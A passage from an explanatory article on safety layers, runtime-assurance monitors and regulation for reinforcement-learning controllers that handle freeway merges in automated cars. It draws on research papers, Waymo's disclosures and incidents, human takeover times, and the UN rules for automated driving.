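"Optimal" therefore means best among policies with a failure probability of exactly zero. In the toy merge, every merge carries a 2 per cent risk, so a perfect filter would block them all. The optimal policy would then be to wait forever, which is worth −10, even though merging is worth 7.8. A real filter can allow merges only by assuming limits on what other drivers can do.

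The filter must also be no stricter than necessary. Suppose merging into a safe gap would earn a reward of 10, but an overcautious filter blocks it for one step. The car then gets −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and training cannot recover the other 2 points.

The theorem assumes an algorithm that already converges, so it does not supply the missing convergence proof for neural networks. Q-learning with a table meets this assumption if its own convergence conditions hold. In the two-state example, the values $w$ and $2w$ still grow without limit when the filter has no actions to block, because the filter then leaves learning unchanged.

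Oh and colleagues tested the idea with soft actor-critic on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid walls and fixed pillars. They could not compute a perfect filter because the exact method handles at most about six continuous state variables, and their robot has more than 40 observations. The state in Lin and colleagues' merging problem has eleven numbers, also more than six. A filter that used a neural network to estimate safety still let some violations through. Another filter, which simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, had no violations in any of five runs per task. Training with either filter achieved rewards at least as high as training without one. But the second filter could count a stopped robot as safe, which would be wrong for a car stopped on a freeway.

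### Corrections as a training signal

The idea of learning from a layer's corrections is older than the theorem. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained a car to stay two seconds behind another. Two rules, called safety cages, set a minimum level of braking. One uses the headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, and the other uses the time to collision. If the car drives at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a leader at 20 m/s, its headway is 1.2 seconds and the first rule requires 40 per cent of full braking. The time to collision is 6 seconds, so the second rule requires none. The car applies the strongest braking set by either rule or the policy, and the policy loses 0.1 points whenever a rule is broken.

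A DDPG policy collided 30 times during training without the cages and never with them. Kuutti and colleagues then switched the cages off for testing. A deliberately small network collided in all 120 test drives after training without cages, but had no collisions after training with them. A larger network drove without collisions either way. Its shortest headway was 1.69 seconds after training with the cages and 1.53 seconds without, but its smallest gap in metres was slightly shorter after training with them. In testing, training with the cages made a clear difference only for the small network.

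A policy can also become dependent on the safety layer. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with and without a barrier-function layer. Some policies also received a *barrier reward*, which penalises proposed actions that break the barrier condition or that the layer has to correct. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random environments.

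| Training | Tested with the layer | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no layer | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Layer only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Layer and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the safety layer was removed, the policy that had trained with the layer alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. This fits the flat-gradient problem, since training gave the first policy little signal about which proposals were unsafe. The two policies trained with a barrier reward did about equally well without the layer, whether or not they had trained with it, so they probably learned most of their safe behaviour from the reward. Training with the layer did help when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The success rates without the layer were then 91.7 per cent for the combined method and 87.6 per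 cent for the barrier reward alone.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, used a barrier reward without a safety layer. Their connected model cars, with a top speed of 1 m/s, shared a simulated intersection. At each step, the reward included a penalty if the cars' proposed actions together violated the barrier conditions. The penalty was proportional to the size of the violation, up to a limit. Over a 60-second test, a policy earned one point for each car that reached its exit, lost one for each collision, and lost more for rough driving.

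| Safety reward | Mean score over all settings | Best score | Correction a filter would have made to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward's main advantage was that it worked at every setting tested. The means depend partly on which settings Xu and Alrifaee tried for the other two rewards. With the best settings, the barrier reward led the time-to-collision reward by less than one point, or less than one extra car reaching its exit. Training with the barrier reward reduced the need for correction partly because the reward and the filter use the same barrier conditions.

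A later test with full-size simulated cars was less favourable. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each reward on a roundabout and an intersection. On the roads where they had trained, policies with a similar barrier reward collided 0.71 times per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for policies with a time-to-collision reward. On unfamiliar roads, the barrier policies collided more often than the time-to-collision policies, at 1.61 times per kilometre compared with 1.27. A new reward that looks ahead until every car has stopped reduced the rates to 0.05 on familiar roads and 0.59 on unfamiliar ones.

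### Why one step ahead is not enough

A safety layer that looks only one step ahead, as the earlier barrier reward does, can run out of safe actions. Suppose the layer allows the gap to shrink by at most 20 per cent in each 0.1-second step. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² approaches a stopped queue at 10 m/s. It covers one metre per step, so the rule has no effect until the gap is 5 metres, but the car needs more than 8 metres to stop. One step later the gap is 4 metres and the rule permits only 8 m/s, but full braking can only slow the car to 9.4 m/s.

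A layer has *recursive feasibility* if a safe action now always leaves a safe action at the next step. To achieve this, Xu and colleagues predict what would happen if every car braked to a standstill along its route. The backup value $B$ is the smallest safety margin during this manoeuvre. The layer allows an action only if

$$B_{k+1}\ge(1-\lambda)B_k$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest share of the backup value that the car may use up in one step. With $\lambda=0.2$ and a gap of 12 metres, the car in the example would stop 3.16 metres short of the queue. If it held its speed for one more step, $B$ would fall to 2.16 metres, which is more than 20 per cent. The layer therefore makes it brake at about 2.2 m/s² while there is still room.

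The proof follows from the definition of $B$. If $B is non-negative, full braking meets the condition because it continues a manoeuvre the layer has already checked. Any other action that meets the condition also keeps $B$ non-negative, so full braking is available again at the next step. If the layer finds no milder correction, it can therefore still brake fully.

The guarantee requires a safe start, cars that move exactly as the model predicts, and reliable messages without delay. It covers only the moments when the controller checks the situation, which it does ten times a second.

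### When every car has its own layer

Safety layers on different cars can conflict even if each works correctly alone. Suppose two cars would stop 2 metres apart if both braked now. If each layer let its car use the whole 2 metres on the assumption that the other car would brake, the cars would collide. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the available space between the cars. The car approaching the other gets the larger share, and both measure their movement along the same line. Each car needs only the other's current state and route, not its next action.

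They tested the layers on ten unsafe policies, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. Each layer ran in 60 one-minute simulations, or about 14 hours of driving summed across cars. A run lost its guarantee if full braking would at some point have broken a safety margin.

| Layer | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching an exit per second |
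|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | None | 0.87 |
| Five one-step layers | 0.25–1.22 | 60 of 60 | Not given | 0.75–1.12 |
| Backup barrier with fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| New layer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under the one-step layers followed a moment when the layer had no solution. Two variants of the new layer indicate that the cause was not looking far enough ahead. The variant that kept the exact shapes of the cars but looked only one step ahead had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, while the one that used simplified shapes but looked ahead to a standstill had none. A third variant, which split the space in half without measuring along a common line, also had no collisions but lost its guarantee in 4 of 60 runs.

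The new layer needed 12.6 milliseconds per decision, well within the 100 available. A central version that corrected all the cars together exceeded 100 milliseconds once there were 20 cars.

The same layer can protect cars while they adapt to a new road. Xu and colleagues trained the ten unsafe policies further with the layer and the correction penalty, and no collisions occurred during this training. Afterwards, with the layer switched off, the policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre, down from 0.89 before the training. Training with the time-to-collision reward and no layer reduced the rate only to 0.59. The new barrier reward alone worked about as well as the layer with the penalty, but the cars collided 0.96 times per kilometre while learning. They did not test the layer without the penalty, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

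Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at a real roundabout with simulated cars controlled by their system. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions in 115 km, though that distance is far too short to compare crash rates with human drivers'. The ride was rougher, with about four times as much jerk.

The time saving depends on every car having the layer. Simulated cars had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a car that was 1.39 seconds away, whereas human drivers had the same chance at 3.89 seconds. In one example, the car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The layer could permit this entry because the other car was certain to brake, which a human driver might not do.

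### Backup manoeuvres that keep the car waiting

A layer can also prevent every collision and leave the car stuck. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three methods that keep a backup manoeuvre ready:

- A *backup control barrier function* corrects the proposed action so that the backup manoeuvre remains safe.
- *Model predictive shielding* checks whether the car could follow its policy for one more step and then switch to the backup. If not, it switches now.
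- *Gatekeeper* tries many switching times and lets the policy continue if any of them is safe.

Gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, because switching after one step is among the options it tries, and it can also accept others. Suppose a car on a ramp is at the last point where it could still stop before the lane ends. Model predictive shielding makes it brake. Gatekeeper could let it continue if the predicted path is safe and, two seconds later, puts the car in the main lane where it can brake safely behind the vehicle ahead.

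In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, a robot has to get through a corridor while a faster obstacle, as wide as the corridor, repeatedly passes through it. The robot's backup manoeuvre is to retreat into a side pocket. The highway simulation uses a detailed car model, and the backup is a lane change. Both simulations have only five trials per method.

| Method | Corridor: policy left unchanged | Corridor: goal reached | Highway: policy left unchanged |
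|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. A car that keeps giving way on a ramp could get stuck the same way and might need a human to take over. But model predictive shielding doesn't always keep vehicles from reaching their goals. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it switched to full braking about 20 times as often as the new layer, yet almost as many cars reached their exits.

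Gatekeeper's advantage depends on longer predictions. In the corridor, it predicted up to 10 seconds ahead before the switch. That is reasonable for an obstacle with known motion, but human drivers are much harder to predict that far ahead. Chen and colleagues' merging supervisor had more collisions with its longest predictions. Kim and colleagues note that all three methods depend on an accurate model and a good backup manoeuvre.

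### Drivers and sensors outside the model

Recursive feasibility is guaranteed only if traffic behaves as the layer's model predicts. Xu and colleagues require 10 centimetres between cars, which is enough if the predictions are exact. But at 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² instead of the expected 6 stops 2.3 metres sooner, and a follower relying on the 10-centimetre margin would hit it. A driver who swerves into the lane can use up the margin even faster.

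Delayed measurements have a similar effect. If the gap to the car in front is shrinking by 5 m/s and the measurement is 0.2 seconds old, the true gap is a metre smaller than the measured one. A designer can increase the required gap to cover such errors, in this case by 3.3 metres for the harder braking and the delay together. But every added metre rules out some gaps that would have been safe, so the car is more likely to wait on the ramp.

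Yang and colleagues left out the safety layer when they moved their method to a real humanoid robot. They argue that noisy estimates of the robot's state make such a layer hard to use, and that a policy can learn to allow for the noise. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in their demonstrations, but it no longer had a component that could block an unsafe action.

### Does the layer only move the burden of proof?

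A designer who adds a safety layer has to show that the layer's model of drivers, brakes and sensors is correct, instead of showing that the network is safe. A sceptic can object that this replaces one unproven claim with another. The usual reply is that a small explicit model is much easier to check. Kuutti and colleagues make this argument for their cages, whose rules are fully readable, so engineers can verify them with established methods.

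Their own rules show that the reply has merit. Suppose a car at 25 m/s approaches a stationary one on a road where full braking is 6 m/s², and its policy does not brake. The rules require full braking only when the time to collision has fallen to one second. By then the car is still travelling at about 21 m/s with 21 metres left, and it needs about 36 metres to stop. The published tests could not reveal this weakness, because the lead car never drove slower than 12 m/s. A short calculation finds it because the rules are explicit, whereas with a network someone would have to think of testing a stationary car.

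The reply doesn't apply to every layer. The filter by Oh and colleagues, which estimates safety with a neural network, is as hard to check as a policy, and it let violations through. Engineers also can't learn from a layer's rules how hard real drivers brake or how often they cut in, so they have to measure both on the road. But they would need the same knowledge to test an unprotected policy in simulation, so the layer adds little to this work. The layer's assumptions are also explicit, and retraining the network doesn't change them.

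How much the layer helps also depends on the policy behind it. Suppose that in one merge in 10,000, another driver exceeds the layer's limits. If the policy fails to keep a safe distance on its own in one merge in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, both occur in one merge in 10 million. If the policy has instead learned to enter every gap the layer permits, each driver who exceeds the limits can cause a crash, and the crash rate could be as high as one in 10,000 merges, about 200 times the estimated human rate over a similar stretch of road.

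## Who or what supervises learned driving on public roads?

An automatic monitor, a person and a regulator can all supervise a learned policy on public roads. During a merge, the monitor can react within tenths of a second, while a person may need more than a second. A regulator can take cars that use the policy off the road, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### A trusted controller in reserve

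Most of the safety layers described so far correct single actions and leave the policy in charge. The *Simplex architecture* can take control away from the policy altogether. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- a *high-performance controller*, here the learned policy, which normally drives but has no safety guarantee
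- a *safe controller*, which is simple enough to verify
- a *safety monitor*, which decides which of the two is in control.

Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, the general term for methods that keep a system safe while an unverified controller operates it.

The safe controller can drive poorly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it only has to maintain or recover safety, not do everything the learned controller does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll and a pull-up. On a ramp, the safe controller might only brake to a stop before the lane ends. The safety argument depends on this controller and the monitor, so the learned policy doesn't need a convergence guarantee.

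### One switch during a merge

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s and has 100 metres of ramp left. Its safe controller can brake at 6 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car covers 5 metres during that delay and another 52.1 metres while braking, so it needs 57.1 metres to stop.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if the safe controller can keep the system safe from then on. At 25 m/s, the car on the ramp is in a recoverable state if it has at least 57.1 metres left. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller slightly earlier, because the learned policy keeps driving until the next check. If checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the policy might accelerate at 3 m/s² between them, the monitor must switch once less than 60.9 metres remain.

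The policy holds the car's speed and aims for a gap on the main road, but the driver behind the gap speeds up and closes it. With 62.5 metres of the lane left, the monitor lets the policy continue. At the next check, 60 metres remain and there is still no safe gap, so the safe controller takes over and stops the car 2.9 metres before the end of the lane.

A monitor could instead simulate the learned policy a short time ahead and switch to the safe controller only when it predicts a crash. This method is common, but Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't guarantee safety, because inertia and delays may already have made a crash unavoidable when the safe controller takes over. If the monitor simulated only one second ahead, it would switch 25 metres before the end of the lane.

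| Ramp left at the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| 60 m | The car stops 2.9 m before the end |
| 55 m | The car reaches the end at 5 m/s |
| 25 m | The car reaches the end at 19.6 m/s |

If there is a safe gap, the monitor can let the policy continue past the last point where the car could stop on the ramp, provided that the safe controller could also complete the merge and then follow the car ahead at a safe distance. After that point, completing the merge is the only way to recover, so the monitor must allow for how hard the driver behind might accelerate before it lets the car pass.

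### How long can the policy stay in control?

A more cautious safe controller leaves the learned policy less time to drive. In the example, the policy had control for 1.6 seconds. If the engineers had verified the safe controller only for a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², the monitor would have switched to it after 0.5 seconds, even on a dry day.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots that follow a path. Its system computes the recoverable states for the current conditions during the drive and can choose among several safe controllers. On a ramp, a similar system could use different limits for dry and wet roads and choose between stopping and completing the merge. However, it would need an estimate of how slippery the road is, and a wrong estimate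 could make the monitor switch too late.

Engineers can also check the safe controller's plan during the drive instead of verifying the controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can be safe even if both controllers are neural networks that occasionally output unsafe commands. In one of the paper's case studies, the method prevented collisions within groups of simulated F-16 aircraft.

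Miller and colleagues add that such a check guarantees safety only if the car can recover from every state the check accepts as safe. For example, a car that has not hit anything may still be too close to the end of the ramp to stop.

Even a monitor that knows which states are recoverable can switch unnecessarily, because the learned policy may have been about to brake anyway. Miller and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch. This gave the untrusted controller considerably more time in control in most of their simulated scenarios, which included aircraft and one vehicle following another. They proved that the best switching policy is safe if its total reward, including penalties for unsafe states, is not negative. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, so the monitor has the same convergence problem as the driving policy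 it supervises.

After a switch to the safe controller, the car also needs a way to resume its journey. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out that the safe controller in the traditional design stays in control forever. A car that stopped at the end of a ramp would stay there. They added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after it makes an unsafe choice. On a freeway ramp, however, the network would then have to merge from rest, which is harder than the merge it just failed to complete.

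### What has Waymo disclosed?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator in which the company's driving system, the Waymo Driver, receives rewards and penalties for its actions. A separate AI system called the Critic evaluates the driving. On the road, an onboard validation layer checks the trajectories that the Driver's machine-learning model proposes.

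Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate "AI-based safety system" that checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and acts as a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. It differs from the Simplex design, which uses a simple, verified monitor. If Waymo's checker is partly learned, Waymo needs evidence that the checker works, in addition to evidence about the Waymo Driver.

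It is also unclear how independent the check is. In the 2025 account, one part of the AI model produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If that part overlooked a motorcycle, it might propose an unsafe path and give the validation layer misleading information. The Driver, the simulator and the Critic are also all based on the same underlying model, so they could share a wrong assumption about how readily people yield. Waymo partly addresses this by having the Critic also analyse recordings from real roads, where the model doesn't determine how people behave.

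Waymo doesn't name its learning algorithm, give its rewards, or mention a convergence guarantee in either account, and it doesn't explain what the car does when the layer rejects a path. It also doesn't say whether it trains merging as a separate task, so there is no basis for assuming that its cars use a single merging policy like those in the simulation studies. Waymo argues against systems in which one network turns raw camera images directly into steering commands, because their failures are hard to understand. Its accounts don't show how other companies' cars merge.

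Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). The service included high-speed merges, exits and lane changes without a human driver, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides to improve how its cars handle construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). It began resuming them in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

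On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways the following week, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

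None of these reports mentions a failed merge, but they show the limits of onboard checks. Even if the validation layer was working as Waymo describes, it did not keep the three cars out of the construction zone. The public accounts don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the zone or the layer accepted a path it should have rejected.

Waymo's overall safety record provides little evidence about merging. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but they drove mostly on city streets for years before the freeway service began.

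### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers tested reinforcement-learning controllers in 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the experiment the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained cruise controllers to dampen stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly brake and speed up again. They used a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded trajectories from Interstate 24. The controller received the distance and speed of the vehicle in front and information about traffic farther ahead. With 4 per cent of vehicles using it, the simulation showed fuel savings of more than 15 per cent on trajectories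 with many stop-and-go waves. This figure was not measured on the 100 vehicles on the road.

Replayed traffic suits car following better than merging. The driver in front seldom reacts to the car behind, so a recording of her speed remains fairly realistic whatever the controller does. The driver behind a merging car is more likely to react to it, which makes a recording of that driver less realistic.

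The Nashville test shows that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can run on real freeway vehicles. It provides no evidence about merging, because a cruise controller doesn't have to choose a gap or enter another lane before its own lane ends.

### What can a person do in four seconds?

At 25 m/s, a car covers the last 100 metres of a ramp in four seconds. It needs 52.1 metres to brake to a stop, so a person has at most 1.9 seconds to notice a problem and start braking. The table shows how quickly the required distance grows. Its response times are assumed for comparison, not measured takeover times.

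| Time before braking starts | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 57 m |
| 1.5 s | 90 m |
| 5 s | 177 m |
| 10 s | 302 m |

A person could also accelerate or steer into a gap, but would first have to find one and check that it was safe.

A *safety driver* is a trained employee who sits behind the wheel during tests and can take over at any time. Waymo continued freeway tests with safety drivers after the California ban. A safety driver can see a gap closing and act before any alarm sounds. But to stop on the ramp, even a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds would have to recognise the danger within the first 0.4 seconds of the four-second approach.

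The driver of a car with an assistance system has the same controls as a safety driver and the same four seconds to respond. A UN Economic Commission for Europe document on these systems (UNECE, 2024) specifies that drivers always remain responsible and must permanently monitor the road and the system. This rule doesn't shorten their response time, and a driver who has been looking at the radio may need longer than a safety driver who has been watching the gap.

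Some more advanced systems, called Level 3, let the driver look away from the road until the car alerts her to take over. If the car in the earlier example alerted her only when its monitor detected trouble, with 60 metres of ramp left, she would have about 0.3 seconds to start braking. The car therefore has to alert her much earlier or handle the emergency itself. China's new mandatory standard requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

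Remote staff usually become involved later still. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't handle, it contacts an employee who assesses its surroundings and advises it how to proceed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The employee can sometimes map out a route around an obstacle. If the employee took three seconds to connect, look at the scene and reply, a car at 25 m/s would have travelled 75 metres. This help is more useful to a car that has already stopped at the end of a ramp, though the car would still have to accelerate into the traffic by itself.

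Human supervisors can catch problems that develop slowly and help a stranded car, but they can't reliably replace an automatic backup in the last seconds of a merge.

### What evidence do regulators require?

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and those in the European Union, while a Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt.

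The binding version of the rules will take longer to enter into force than the month or so that UN News expected. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to the treaty notification (United Nations, 2026). The regulation then takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Both versions require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers do this mainly through a *safety case*, a structured document that sets out safety claims and the arguments and evidence for them. They must also have an audited process for managing safety, test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after deployment.

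A report of a March 2026 session, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), confirms that the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. For a merging policy, the manufacturer would have to argue that its tests cover enough kinds of traffic, including drivers who refuse to yield.

The rules also require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. In a merging test, that would include showing that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

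None of this requires a proof that training converges. The main requirements of the draft template, as listed in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, cover driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment, but not convergence. Professor Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the regulation technology neutral. A manufacturer can therefore use a learned policy or hand-written rules, as long as it can show that the car drives safely.

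The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, similarly require manufacturers to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Among industry standards, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products.

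A manufacturer could include a convergence proof in its safety case, but it would still need evidence that the reward and the traffic model are right. A verified safe controller would strengthen the safety case more, because it limits what the car can do even when the policy is wrong.

Without a convergence guarantee, retraining may produce a worse policy, so companies have to reassess the system after each significant change. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it deploys safety-relevant software updates or expands into new areas. Such a review can catch a worse policy if the tests include the situations in which it fails.

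The California ban shows how hard it is to be sure of that. Construction zones are a foreseeable hazard, and Waymo had already paused its freeway service once to improve how its cars handled them. The cars still entered one in November, about three months after the service resumed. California's DMV will keep the restrictions until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.
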